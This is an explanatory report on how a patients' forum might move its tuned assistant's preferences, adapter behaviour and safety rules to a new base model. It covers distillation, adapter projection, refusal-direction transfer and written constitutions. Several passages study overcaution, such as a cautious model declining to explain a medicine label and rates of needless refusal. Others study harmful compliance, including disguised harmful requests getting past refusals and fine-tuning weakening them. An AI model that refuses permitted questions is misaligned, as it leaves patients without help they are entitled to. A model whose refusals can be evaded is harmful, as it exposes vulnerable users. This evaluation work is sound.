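The figure of 100,000 concerns only one value difference, so it can't be treated as a general threshold. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers longer than one word, but those answers were strings built by a search to score well. Nobody has shown how a preference for the word "Freedom" would affect advice about nausea.

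Even so, few communities could collect data on this scale. PRISM contains 68,371 ratings from 8,011 conversations with well over a thousand paid participants. They rated up to four answers to their first message and two at each later turn, so the ratings yield at most about 66,000 pairs, many of which share an answer. By comparison, the forum has 12,000 pairs.

The forum could add public comparisons to its own until it had 100,000, but then strangers would supply nearly nine-tenths of the data. Their preferences would dilute both the base model's leanings and the forum's preferences.

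The value of preference data depends on more than its size, and the Community Alignment dataset shows what else a community could record. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, giving more than 25,000 judgments on shared questions alone. The median participant completed 26 conversations, against 6 in PRISM. A community can use shared questions to see where people disagree, and long individual records to see whether the same people keep disagreeing. The forum could get both by asking ten members to judge the same few hundred questions.

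### Relabelling with the new model's answers

Old answers become outdated faster than members' wishes do, so the forum's safest course is to keep the questions and make new pairs of answers. It should start while the old model still runs. For each pair, it should save the question, both answers, the member's choice and reason, the date, and the model's name and settings. If the provider reports the probability its model assigned to each answer, the forum should save that too, because RePO can use it.

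The file should also record who made each choice, using a code instead of a name. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) gives each participant a code that links their conversations to their survey answers, and it keeps their written feedback with their ratings. Even coded records can identify someone in a patients' forum, so the forum would have to store the list matching codes to members separately and ask members for permission.

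The next step is to check the old pairs. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran a reward model over five public preference datasets. In four of them, it agreed with the recorded choice in only 70% to 80% of pairs. They then built a mixture without the doubtful and repetitive pairs, which outperformed the best original dataset while being 30% smaller. Data that works well for one model also seems to work well for others. When they trained Llama and Qwen on each of the five datasets, the same three performed best for both models, in the same order.

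The forum shouldn't copy their filter exactly. A general reward model might prefer a full answer that names a dose, while every member prefers one that leaves the dose out. Deleting that pair would remove the preference the forum wanted to teach. It would be better to have members review the disagreements, since they can tell a mistake from a local norm.

The new model then answers each old question several times. Zhang and colleagues used 64 answers per question, which would mean 768,000 for the forum, though fewer may be enough. The answers should vary. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that a model's default answers are so alike that people's choices between them reveal little about how their preferences differ. The dataset therefore contains sets of deliberately different answers. The forum could ask for one blunt answer, one gentle answer and one that puts the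 practical steps first.

A reward model trained on the old pairs, or a language model given the forum's criteria, can score the new answers. Zhang and colleagues used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the answer whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average as the rejected one, because earlier work had found that models learn more from this than from the worst answer. If the scores for a question average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the rejected answer is the one with the score nearest to 0.

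Members need to check a sample of the resulting pairs, because models are poor at predicting individual choices. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o role-play each participant and pick a favourite from that person's real conversations with the four models. It matched the participant's choice 40% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. GPT-4o was much better at predicting the overall ranking of the four models, so the forum could reasonably use a model to compare two training runs, but not to decide what members want.

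Four hundred randomly chosen pairs would make a useful sample. If members agree with 80% of the labels, the rate for the whole set is probably between 76% and 84%. Two members should judge each pair to measure how often members agree with each other, because the labels can't be expected to match members' judgments more often than that. This would take about 27 hours, compared with 400 hours to compare everything again. The forum should add extra pairs on doses and overdoses, where a few wrong labels could do the most harm.

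The forum can then run DPO on the new pairs, perhaps mixed with the more plausible old ones. Pan and colleagues tested such mixtures by replacing 10% of an old dataset with on-policy data. The win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. A modest number of new pairs may therefore be enough if the old answers the forum keeps are good.

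### Turning comparisons into written principles

A community can also try to extract the reasons behind its comparisons and transfer those instead of the answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how to turn a set of comparisons into a short list of principles, called a constitution. A language model reads the comparisons and proposes principles that might explain the choices. A program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The method then tests the remaining principles against the comparisons and discards those that match the choices poorly.

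To test how well the principles reconstruct the members' choices, another language model applies them to the pairs without seeing those choices. The score is the share of its choices that match the members'. From the forum's data, the method might produce "prefer answers that explain a symptom before sending the patient to a clinic", which members may have followed for years without writing it down. It might also produce "prefer longer answers". The forum could keep the first principle and drop the second.

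The list loses a good deal of information. It can't include every exception, and a concern that appears in only twenty pairs will probably be filtered out, even if those pairs are about overdoses. The list also tends to leave out minority preferences. Suppose 70% of members want blunt answers and 30% want gentle ones. A principle that always favours bluntness reproduces 70% of their choices. Favouring bluntness at random 70% of the time reflects the membership better but reproduces only 58% of the choices (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so a method that maximizes the share of choices reproduced will always favour bluntness.

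The score also depends on which model applied the principles. Another model may apply "gentle" differently and reproduce fewer of the members' choices from the same list. The forum should therefore keep its original pairs, even after it has a list it likes, so that it can repeat the test on each new model.

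## Moving a fine-tuned adapter to another base model

An adapter fits only one base model, so detaching it from the old model and attaching it to the new one rarely works. If it did, it would be simpler than retraining on saved comparisons, which takes money and members' time. The forum can sometimes move the behaviour the adapter produced by recording the old model's answers and training the new model on them.

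### What the adapter adds to a layer

A language model is a stack of layers. Much of a layer's work is multiplying a list of numbers, x, by a large matrix of weights, W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds a smaller calculation:

output = Wx + BAx

The layer then behaves as if its weights were W + BA. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A is 16 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 16, so LoRA trains 131,072 weights for this matrix, or 0.8% of the number in W. A reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 into 4,096 corrections.

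A full adapter has such a pair for every matrix it modifies. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studies how to keep a phone's personal adapter when the phone's model changes. It reports that a rank-16 adapter for the small model Qwen3-1.7B contains 17.4 million numbers and takes up 35 megabytes.

An adapter can't load on a model with a different width, which is the length of the list x. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) lists a width of 3,584 for Qwen2.5-7B and 4,096 for Qwen3-8B. In an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B, A has 3,584 columns, so it can't be multiplied by a list of 4,096 numbers. Layers can differ too. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, while its successor Qwen3.5-2B has 24, and three in four of those use a different attention mechanism that lacks some of the matrices an adapter for the older model corrects.

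Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B have the same width, so an adapter might load on both but could still fail to work as intended. Consider a toy layer with only two numbers. In the old model, the first number is high when a message mentions a dose, and raising the second makes the answer more cautious. Training gives the adapter A = (1, 0), which selects the first number, and a B that adds twice that amount to the second. The old model represents a message about a dose as (1, 0), so the adapter makes its answer more cautious. Another model of the same shape may represent a dose as (0, 1). The adapter then adds nothing for messages about doses, and instead applies its correction to whatever the new model represents as (1, 0), perhaps a question about travel. The same problem occurs in real models, although they spread such signals over thousands of numbers.

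### Copying the adapter unchanged

Copying an adapter to another base model takes almost no effort, but the adapter may perform worse there. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with an adapter for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The study trained the base model further on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news, one after another, and attached the old adapter after each stage. The adapter always did worse than on the original base, but always better than no adapter at all. Among the updated models, it did best after news, the last stage, so the damage depends on what an update teaches as well as how much training it involves.

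Xu and colleagues then used the old adapter as a starting point for retraining. They blended it with a compressed version of the change in the base model's weights, tested 20 blends on 512 held-out examples, and trained from the best one. Early in training, they used a penalty to keep the adapter close to that starting point, then relaxed it. The best blends always scaled up the old adapter, to between 1.4 and 1.9 times its original size.

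The paper's main result is a speedup of up to 8.9 times. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, a fresh adapter took 255,328 seconds to reach 91% accuracy, and the new method took 28,802. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's figure for a fresh adapter's complete training run on that task, which is 2,791 minutes, or about 167,000 seconds. The totals for six tasks are a safer guide. Including the search for a blend, the new method took 5,437 minutes and fresh adapters took 12,628, so the new method was 2.3 times as fast. Copying the old adapter and continuing to train it was already 1.9 times as fast, so most of the saving came from having the old adapter. Average final accuracy was similar, at 89.9% for the new method and 88.8% for fresh adapters.

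These updates were mild, and a developer's real update can change the model far more. In the retraining experiments, Xu and colleagues simulated each update with a separate LoRA adapter because they lacked the hardware to retrain the whole model.

Chen and colleagues copied personal adapters from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version with the same layers and vocabulary but further training. Each adapter predicted which of 15 tags a particular person would give a film. The adapters were 7.2 percentage points less accurate on the newer version than on the old one. Accuracy fell for 18 of 19 people, and 23% of the answers that had been right became wrong.

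Retraining from the old adapter didn't help here either. It scored 1.0 point lower than retraining from a general film-tagging adapter made for the new base. This conflicts less with Xu and colleagues' result than it seems to, because they compared the old adapter with a blank one. A patients' forum would probably face the same choice, since it is unlikely to find a ready-made adapter for its illness on the new base. *GRAFT* (2026), which reuses adapters across different base models, also treats an ordinary old adapter only as a starting point for training. If the forum has the adapter file and its shapes match the new base, it could try training from the old adapter and from a blank one on a few hundred pairs before paying for a full run.

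Copying only part of an adapter has even less effect. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini has the same width and number of layers as Phi-3.5-mini, but some of its attention matrices have different shapes, so Chen and colleagues copied only the parts of the adapter that fit. This changed 107 of 2,555 predictions and raised accuracy by 0.3 points.

### Projecting the adapter into the new model

Some researchers have tried to translate an adapter mathematically, using only the weights of the two base models. Their methods rely on singular value decomposition, which rewrites any weight matrix as

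W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are the input directions the layer responds to, the numbers in Σ are how strongly it responds to each, and the columns of U are the corresponding output directions. If two models have similar directions, a correction expressed in one model's directions might also work in the other.

Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LORA-X*, designed an adapter with this in mind. It keeps the base model's directions fixed and trains only changes to the 320 largest strengths, so it has 320 numbers per matrix. To move it, they project the update onto the new model's directions:

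new update = UₜUₜᵀ × old update × VₜVₜᵀ

where Uₜ and Vₜ come from the new model. When the widths differ, they first fit a linear map between the two sets of directions.

Moving the adapter by projection worked fairly well for image generators within one family. On one pair of models, the moved adapter scored 0.307 for image quality and fit to the prompt, compared with 0.296 for an adapter trained directly on the new model. An ordinary rank-32 LoRA adapter did much worse after the same projection, scoring 0.247 compared with 0.315 for one trained directly. The only test on text used two versions of TinyLlama, a very small language model. Farhadzadeh and colleagues leave transfer between different language-model designs to future work.

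The forum's adapter is an ordinary LoRA. *GRAFT* points out that converting an ordinary LoRA to the special form means retraining it on the original data. If the forum has that data, it may as well retrain the adapter on the new model instead.

Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, try to move ordinary adapters between model families without any data or training. For each matrix that the adapter modifies, their method works as follows:

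1. Find the 320 strongest directions in the old base's weights, Uₛ and Vₛ, and in the new base's weights, Uₜ and Vₜ.
2. Find the matrix P that brings PUₛ as close as possible to Uₜ, and a second matrix that does the same for Vₛ and Vₜ.
3. Apply these matrices to obtain aligned directions, Ũ and Ṽ.
4. Project the old update, ΔWₛ, onto the aligned directions to obtain the new one: ΔWₜ = Ũ(ŨᵀΔWₛṼ)Ṽᵀ.

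The program matches matrices by name and skips any that the new model lacks. The whole transfer took about six minutes on one data-centre graphics card.

There are mathematical reasons to doubt that much of the adapter survives. Step 2 can always find an exact match because the 320 old directions are independent of one another, so it pairs the strongest old direction with the strongest new one, the second with the second, and so on, whether or not they have similar roles. The printed formula for step 4 also works only if the two models have the same width, so the program must do something slightly different for models of different widths.

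Step 4 can also discard most of the update. Xia and colleagues chose 320 directions because these capture over 99% of the energy (the sum of squared entries) of a weight matrix in the base model, but an adapter's update may lie in other directions. In a model with a width of 3,072, an update in random directions would keep only (320 / 3,072)², or about 1%, of its energy. A trained adapter's update isn't random and probably keeps more, though Xia and colleagues don't measure how much.

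The experiments used four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and four multiple-choice tests. Xia and colleagues report that moved adapters improved accuracy by 0.848% on average relative to the base model, close to the 0.976% for adapters trained directly on it. Averaging the individual results in the paper gives a wider gap, with 0.67% for moved adapters and 1.32% for directly trained ones. Two of the 16 results for moved adapters account for four-fifths of their total gain, and another four had the same accuracy as the base model.

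The adapters also had little to transfer in these tests, because direct training barely changed most scores. It had its largest effect on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage, where it raised Llama's accuracy from 56.6% to 60.9%. The moved adapter reached 56.7%, so almost none of that gain carried over. This is the closest the paper comes to testing strong tuning. The tests don't address the harder question of whether a forum's habits of tone and caution would survive the move.

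*DART* (2026), which moves adapters between video generators, warns that keeping most of an update's energy doesn't establish that the adapter's effect survives. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) compared 20 adapters for different tasks, all made by the same program, and found that only 11.6% of the energy distinguished one from another. A projection could therefore keep the shared 88% and lose what made an adapter useful.

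Chen and colleagues also tried an older mapping method, LoRASuite, to move an adapter from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini. They wrote their own implementation from the published equations because the released code didn't support these models. Phi-4-mini tagged 8.9% of films correctly with the mapped adapter, compared with 26.3% with no adapter.

### Training the new model on the old model's answers

Distillation avoids the problem of matching weights by training the new model to imitate the old one's answers. The two models can differ in width, number of layers and vocabulary because only their outputs have to be comparable.

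Chen and colleagues designed their version for phones, where personal data should stay on the device and the user's past choices may no longer be available. The main experiment used 19 people from a public dataset, each with 92 to 251 tagged films. A general tagging adapter, trained on other people's films, represented the one a phone maker would supply. The researchers trained it further on three-quarters of a person's films to produce the personal adapter, and kept the remaining quarter for testing. They did this four times so that every film was in the test set once.

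Starting afresh with the new general adapter lost 15.4 points when the base model changed from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B, and 12.1 points when it changed from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B. The lost points are the value of the personal tuning, which a community stands to lose if it takes nothing with it.

The researchers then assumed that the phone still had film descriptions but not the person's tags. The old personal model reads each description and gives a probability for each of the 15 tags. The phone saves these, unloads the old model and trains the new one to match them by reducing

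loss = Σ p_old(tag) × log(p_old(tag) / p_new(tag))

where the sum runs over the tags. Suppose the old model gives a film a 60% chance of "dark comedy" and 40% of "violence". If the new model gives 90% and 10%, both models choose "dark comedy", but the loss is 0.31. It falls to zero only when the new model also gives 60% and 40%. The new model thus learns how close the old one came to choosing differently. Copying only the top tag was 1.8 to 3.3 points less accurate.

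The table shows the percentage of films tagged correctly.

| Model and method | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model with personal adapter | 54.3 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| New model with general adapter | 38.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| New model with eight of the person's tagged films in the prompt | 39.4 | 49.8 | 50.9 |
| Distillation on the person's films, top tag only | 53.3 | 56.2 | 55.0 |
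| Distillation on the person's films, all probabilities | 56.2 | 59.5 | 56.7 |
| Distillation on 512 public films, all probabilities | 53.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 |
| Retraining on the person's tags | 56.7 | 61.2 | 57.2 |

When distillation used a person's own films, the new model matched the old model's accuracy and came within 1.7 points of retraining on the real tags. The benefit came from the personal tuning. When the teacher was the old model with only its general adapter, the new model scored 10.6 to 15.0 points below the old personal model.

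The old adapter had trained on those same films, so its answers largely reproduced the person's own tags, which helps explain why the method works without the originals. Public films gave somewhat worse results because the old model had to predict what the person would have said about them. The forum members' 12,000 saved questions would therefore be better prompts than questions from elsewhere.

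Distillation also improves with more prompts. A second task was to predict the star ratings that 100 people gave with their product reviews, using 450 training reviews per person. Distillation on 128 of each person's reviews reached 72.9%, slightly below the old model's 73.8%. With all 450 it reached 74.5%, compared with 75.1% for retraining on the real ratings.

Free text was harder. The researchers had ten people's adapters write news headlines in each person's style, then measured the overlap with the headlines that person had written. The new model learned from one of the old model's headlines per article, since there was no short list of options with probabilities. Distillation on 512 articles scored 12.3 on the smaller Qwen upgrade and 13.6 on the larger one, close to the old models' 12.7 and 13.4. Retraining on people's own headlines did better, at 13.1 and 14.6. An assistant's advice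 is more like a headline than a tag, so the forum should expect distillation to preserve roughly what it has. It should also keep its members' own example answers, since retraining on them may give a better result.

Distillation also copies mistakes. In the tagging test, the new model tended to keep the old one's wrong answers, while retraining on real tags corrected more of those errors. If the forum's old assistant sometimes named a dose, the new one would learn to do so. The forum should therefore run the saved answers through its guard model and remove any that fail before training.

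All these tasks were narrow, and the models had at most about 4 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that the method would transfer a community's way of handling a frightened patient, or how it would work on a model a hundred times larger. The result for prompts with tagged examples may also hold only for small models. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models did better with a person's past examples in the prompt than with a personal adapter.

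### When the old model is closed

A provider's customer usually sees only the text of the answers, but this can be enough for distillation. *MENTOR* (2026), a system for keeping AI agents to prescribed procedures, originally relied on OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 to assign labels. The researchers used about 10,000 of these labels to train a LoRA adapter on Qwen3-4B, which anyone can download. The small model gave results comparable to GPT-4.1's. Assigning labels is again a narrow task, and the training data closely matched the test. But the forum's screening of messages is the same kind of work, and the small model runs on a machine the forum could own.

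The forum can also estimate missing probabilities. For example, it can ask the old model 20 times whether to flag a message and count how often it says yes. This works for short labels but not for long advice, where the wording will differ almost every time.

Another approach is to describe the adapter's effects in words. Swadha and colleagues gave an AI agent access to a base model and its tuned version, had it find situations where the two acted differently, and asked it to write instructions that would produce the tuned behaviour. Any model can read these instructions. They tested this on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on a shelf. The adapter had raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 25% to 81%. With the instructions in the prompt and no adapter, the same base model recovered 58% of that gain when the agent had one attempt at writing them,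 and 71% when a stronger agent could see how well they worked and revise them. One set of instructions also raised the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B, which can't load the adapter, from 5% to 55%, partly by showing it how to write valid commands.

The adapter contributed less than these figures suggest. An agent that could revise its document but never saw the adapter did just as well, because sensible household behaviour is easy to guess. The adapter mattered when its behaviour was arbitrary. On a task with peculiar formatting conventions, documents based on the right adapter produced exact matches 21% of the time, compared with 0% for documents based on a wrong one.

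Arbitrary rules were also hard to pass on. Swadha and colleagues trained adapters to follow pointless rules, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. The agents wrote down the right rule in 10 of 12 sessions, but the small model reading the document followed it in only 0.5% of games for one rule and 5.3% for the other. Stating the rule directly raised these rates only to 3% and 19%. Stronger models may well follow instructions better. A forum might benefit most from a list of habits missing from its rulebook, which members could then accept or reject.

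### What each route requires

The choice depends first on whether the community has the adapter file and can download both base models. The contract terms discussed earlier, on training with a model's answers, may still prohibit distillation.

| Route | What the community needs | Open to a closed provider's customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Adapter file and a downloadable new base of the same shape | No |
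| Retraining from the old adapter, as in Xu and colleagues | Adapter file, weights of both bases and labelled training data | No |
| Projecting a special adapter, as in Farhadzadeh and colleagues | Adapter trained in that form from the start and weights of both bases | No |
| Projecting an ordinary adapter, as in Xia and colleagues | Adapter file and weights of both bases | No |
| Distillation, as in Chen and colleagues | Access to the old tuned model, prompts and a new model that allows tuning | Yes, usually from text answers alone |
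| Written instructions, as in Swadha and colleagues | Access to the old model with and without its tuning | Yes |
| Retraining on the original labels | The labels and a new model that allows tuning | Yes |

If the new provider accepts training files, the forum can upload the old model's answers as examples for the new model to imitate, even if that model is closed. If the provider offers no tuning, the forum can move only its written instructions and whatever examples fit in a prompt.

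Distillation and written instructions both depend on the old model still running. A community with a tuned GPT-4o at OpenAI has until 14 January 2027 to collect the model's answers, but it can choose a new model later. It can still use the original labels after that date.

The patients' forum could start by sending all 12,000 saved questions to both its tuned model and the untuned version of the same base. Where the two answers are similar, the tuning made little difference, and any good new model may do just as well. The questions where the answers differ show most clearly what the adapter learned. Members could read a few hundred of these and decide which differences they want to keep. The 600 test questions should stay out of the training file, since a model trained on the answers would pass the test without learning the forum's norms.

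## Safety tuning and written rules on a new model

Even if members like the assistant after the forum retrains it on a new base model, it may not refuse the same questions as the old one. Some of the old assistant's safety behaviour came from its provider, and the forum never had a copy of it.

### Three layers of safety behaviour

Safety behaviour comes from three layers. Built-in training is what the provider taught the model before the forum used it, such as refusing to help build a weapon. Community tuning is what the forum added, such as leaving out doses. Run-time rules, which apply only while the model is answering, include the forum's rulebook in the prompt, the provider's usage policies and any guard models.

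When the forum changes providers, it loses the old model's built-in training and gets the new model's instead. It has to rebuild its own tuning from saved comparisons or the old model's answers. It can keep its rulebook unchanged, but the new provider's policies and filters replace the old ones. A member who writes about an overdose could therefore get a very different response, even if the forum has rebuilt its tuning perfectly.

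Models start with different safety rules. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) asked four models to state their safety rules for 45 categories, and all four gave the same type of rule for only five of them. GPT-4.1 described rules that depend on context for 71% of the categories, while the DeepSeek and Llama models described absolute rules for more than 70%. The models didn't reliably follow the rules they stated, so these results are only a rough guide to how a new model would behave after a forum moves.

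A written policy in the prompt can make up for some of these differences. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) tested models on questions that a company's custom policy prohibited. Without the policy in the prompt, Qwen3-32B gave more prohibited answers than OpenAI's and Meta's models. With the policy, violations fell for every model, and most for Qwen3. But these policies added prohibitions, while the forum also needs frank answers about side effects and overdoses. A prompt may not undo a refusal that the provider trained into the model.

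### Copying a safety direction to another model

Researchers can copy one piece of safety behaviour between models without retraining. As a model reads a request, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, ran 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests through a model, averaged the activations for each set at one layer, and subtracted:

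safety direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

They then changed the model's weights slightly so that its layers pushed the activations further in this direction, which made the model refuse more harmful requests.

Like an adapter, the direction fits only a model of the same width. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B have the same width, so Abu Shairah and colleagues could try each model's direction in the other. The table shows the percentage of disguised harmful requests that got past each model's refusals in one test.

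| Model | Unchanged | With its own direction | With the other model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.2 | 43.9 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.3 | 72.6 | 76.9 |

The smaller model did better with the larger one's direction than with its own. The larger model did slightly worse with the smaller one's direction than with its own, but still better than with none. The swap involved only one pair of models, both from Alibaba, and both had already learned to refuse harmful requests. The borrowed direction may only have strengthened that existing behavior, so the swap doesn't show that a community could give a new model a norm it lacks.

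Models of different widths need a translation step. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, ran 500,000 texts through two models and fitted a mapping, essentially a rotation, that lines up one model's activations with the other's. They could then map a direction from Google's Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.1 8B and use it to steer Llama, which means adding the direction to Llama's activations while it is writing.

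They scored steering by how much more often the text expressed a chosen topic. A score of 0 meant no increase, and 100 meant every text expressed it. Averaged over five layers, directions computed inside Llama scored 37.8 and the mapped directions scored 32.2. The gap was largest in the middle of the model, at 14 points, while near the start the mapped direction scored slightly higher.

The topics were everyday ones, such as gardening and video games. Getting a model to mention gardening is much easier than getting it to handle an overdose carefully, which requires recognising when caution is needed. Even simple behaviours don't always transfer. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) mapped directions between two Gemma 2 models to change the language of the answers. The method worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

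Both methods require reading the old model's activations to find the direction, then changing the new model's weights or activations to apply it. A closed provider's customers can do neither. The forum could try these methods if it moved from one open-weight model to another, but then it could also retrain, which is better tested for norms as specific as its own.

### What to test again after retraining

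Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, even when the training data is harmless. The forum therefore can't rely on the new base model's safety record and should test its own tuned version after every training run.

The community should measure both how often the assistant helps with requests it should refuse (harmful compliance) and how often it refuses harmless ones (needless refusal), because improving one can make the other worse. When Abu Shairah and colleagues strengthened refusals in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the share of harmful requests it refused rose from 90.4% to 99.3%, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 98.6% to 91.4%. The 7-billion-parameter version lost only one percentage point on harmless requests.

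The forum's current tests could miss this problem. An answer that names a dose fails, so an assistant that refuses every question about medication would pass.

Public test sets are also unlikely to cover the forum's sensitive topics. The harmless requests in that experiment came from a general collection of instructions, so they would be a poor test of how a model talks to a frightened patient. The forum should write pairs of messages that look alike but need different answers. For example, one member asks about the signs of an overdose because she may have taken her tablets twice, and another asks because she wants to die. Both need a poison helpline and the second also needs crisis support, so a model that only refuses would fail them both.

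It would help to run these tests on the untuned new model, on the tuned model, and on the tuned model with the rulebook in its prompt. If the untuned model already refuses too much, the cause is its built-in training or the provider's filters. If the refusals appear only with the rulebook, the forum can fix them by changing a sentence in it.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Written rules are the easiest part of a community's safety work to read, debate and correct. A large group can also write them together. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on rules written with 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region.

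Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start the discussion, and participants had to vote on at least 30 before adding their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that training couldn't satisfy, which left 275.

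Polis then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers ranked each statement by multiplying its support in the two groups:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2

A statement with 90% support in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.77, while one with 95% and 60% scores 0.57. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic had published for its Claude models. This put the cut-off at 0.723.

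The formula is stricter than a majority vote, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to object that this process involves a kind of majority rule. Suppose a third of the forum's members oppose the rule against recommending doses. If they form a separate group, the rule scores 1 × 0 = 0. If they are spread evenly across two groups, it scores 0.67 × 0.67, or about 0.44. The rule fails either way, although two-thirds of members want it. A united minority can block a rule, but it can't pass one that the majority opposes. A forum that used the method would need another way to decide contested safety rules.

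The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model picks the better of two answers according to such principles, replacing many of the human comparisons. One model was trained on the public's constitution and the other on Anthropic's, with everything else kept the same.

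The two models scored about the same on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, and human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. The public's model explained why scientists accept that the moon landing was real when asked whether it was faked, while the other model declined to answer.

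None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle in its constitution. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which would be risky for a forum that wants both frankness and gentleness.

Anyone can copy a constitution to another model, but the training may not work as well there. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B, which is far smaller than the 52-billion-parameter model Anthropic used to develop the method. The success rate of attacks fell by 40.8%, but helpfulness also fell by 9.8%. The final model showed clear signs of collapse, probably because its own answers were too poor to learn from.

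### Whether models follow the same rules alike

The evidence closest to the forum's situation comes from medical ethics. *MedConstBench* (2026) gave ten models various written constitutions and scored their answers to ethical dilemmas. A constitution labelled WHO worked best for eight of the ten, but Llama-3-8B's score fell from 1.57 to 1.25 with it. Every model improved with at least one constitution, so written rules can help, but a community can't tell from the text alone whether a given set will help a particular model.

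Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, turned published rulebooks into test questions and wrote four versions of each question, from a plain request to one that pushes the model to break the rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 59% of the rules in all four versions, GPT-4o with 28% and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 16%. The test seems to measure how well a model's usual behaviour fits the rules, not how well it obeys a rulebook in its prompt. The scores also depended on which AI model graded the answers, though the ranking hardly changed.

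A provider's own models don't necessarily follow its rules best. GPT-4o broke the firm rules in OpenAI's published specification in 36% of tests, and two Claude models broke them in about 19%. The newer GPT-5.5 broke them less often than GPT-4o but more often than the Claude models. *SpecEval* (2025) also found a gap of nearly 20% between providers in how reliably their models followed the providers' own published guidelines.

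Some of the variation comes from how models interpret the wording. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three leading models OpenAI's full specification and asked them to judge 5,000 answers against it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% as problematic, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36% each. One answer explained how a bank might assess a loan. OpenAI's o3 flagged it as breaking a rule on regulated advice because it lacked a disclaimer, but Claude found no violation. The researchers chose scenarios where values conflict, so the models would probably agree more on everyday questions.

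Models also write different rules from the same evidence. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) used DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini to extract separate lists of principles from the PRISM comparisons. Both lists predicted about 66% of unseen choices, but their content differed substantially. This is another reason for members to review any list that a model drafts.

### One dose rule on two models

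Suppose the forum's rulebook contains the sentence "Never recommend a dose", and the forum tries it on two hypothetical models, a cautious one that tends to avoid medical questions and a direct one that tends to answer them in full. Each model could give answers that fit its own interpretation of the rule but that the forum doesn't want.

| What the member asks | What the forum wants | Cautious model | Direct model |
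|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to take two tablets after missing one | An explanation of the risk, and a pointer to the leaflet or a pharmacist | Declines to discuss doses | Quotes the leaflet and tells her to take one |
| What "twice daily" on a label means | A plain explanation | Declines, since the question concerns a dose | Explains it |
| What to do after perhaps taking her tablets twice | A poison helpline first | Says only "consult your doctor" | Estimates whether the amount is dangerous |

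The short rule doesn't settle whether quoting a leaflet counts as recommending a dose. Even "don't take two" is a kind of dosing advice. The old model may have learned how to handle such cases from hundreds of comparisons during tuning, so nobody needed to write the answers down.

A better version would be: "Do not tell a member how many tablets or milligrams to take, even by quoting a leaflet. Do explain what a label means and why doubling up can be risky. If a member may have taken too much, give the poison helpline first." The ban on quoting mainly corrects the direct model, and the permission to explain mainly corrects the cautious one. The forum should keep both instructions, because it can't know which kind of model it will move to next.

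If the cautious model still won't explain a label, the forum can add members' own example answers to its training file, as long as the new provider allows tuning. Otherwise, the forum may have to choose a different model.

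## Moderation records as material for a new system

The forum's moderators have spent years settling hard cases about doses in members' posts to one another. A new assistant or filter could learn how the forum applies its rulebook from their 30,000 decisions, though how much it can learn depends on what the moderators wrote down.

### What a record needs to hold

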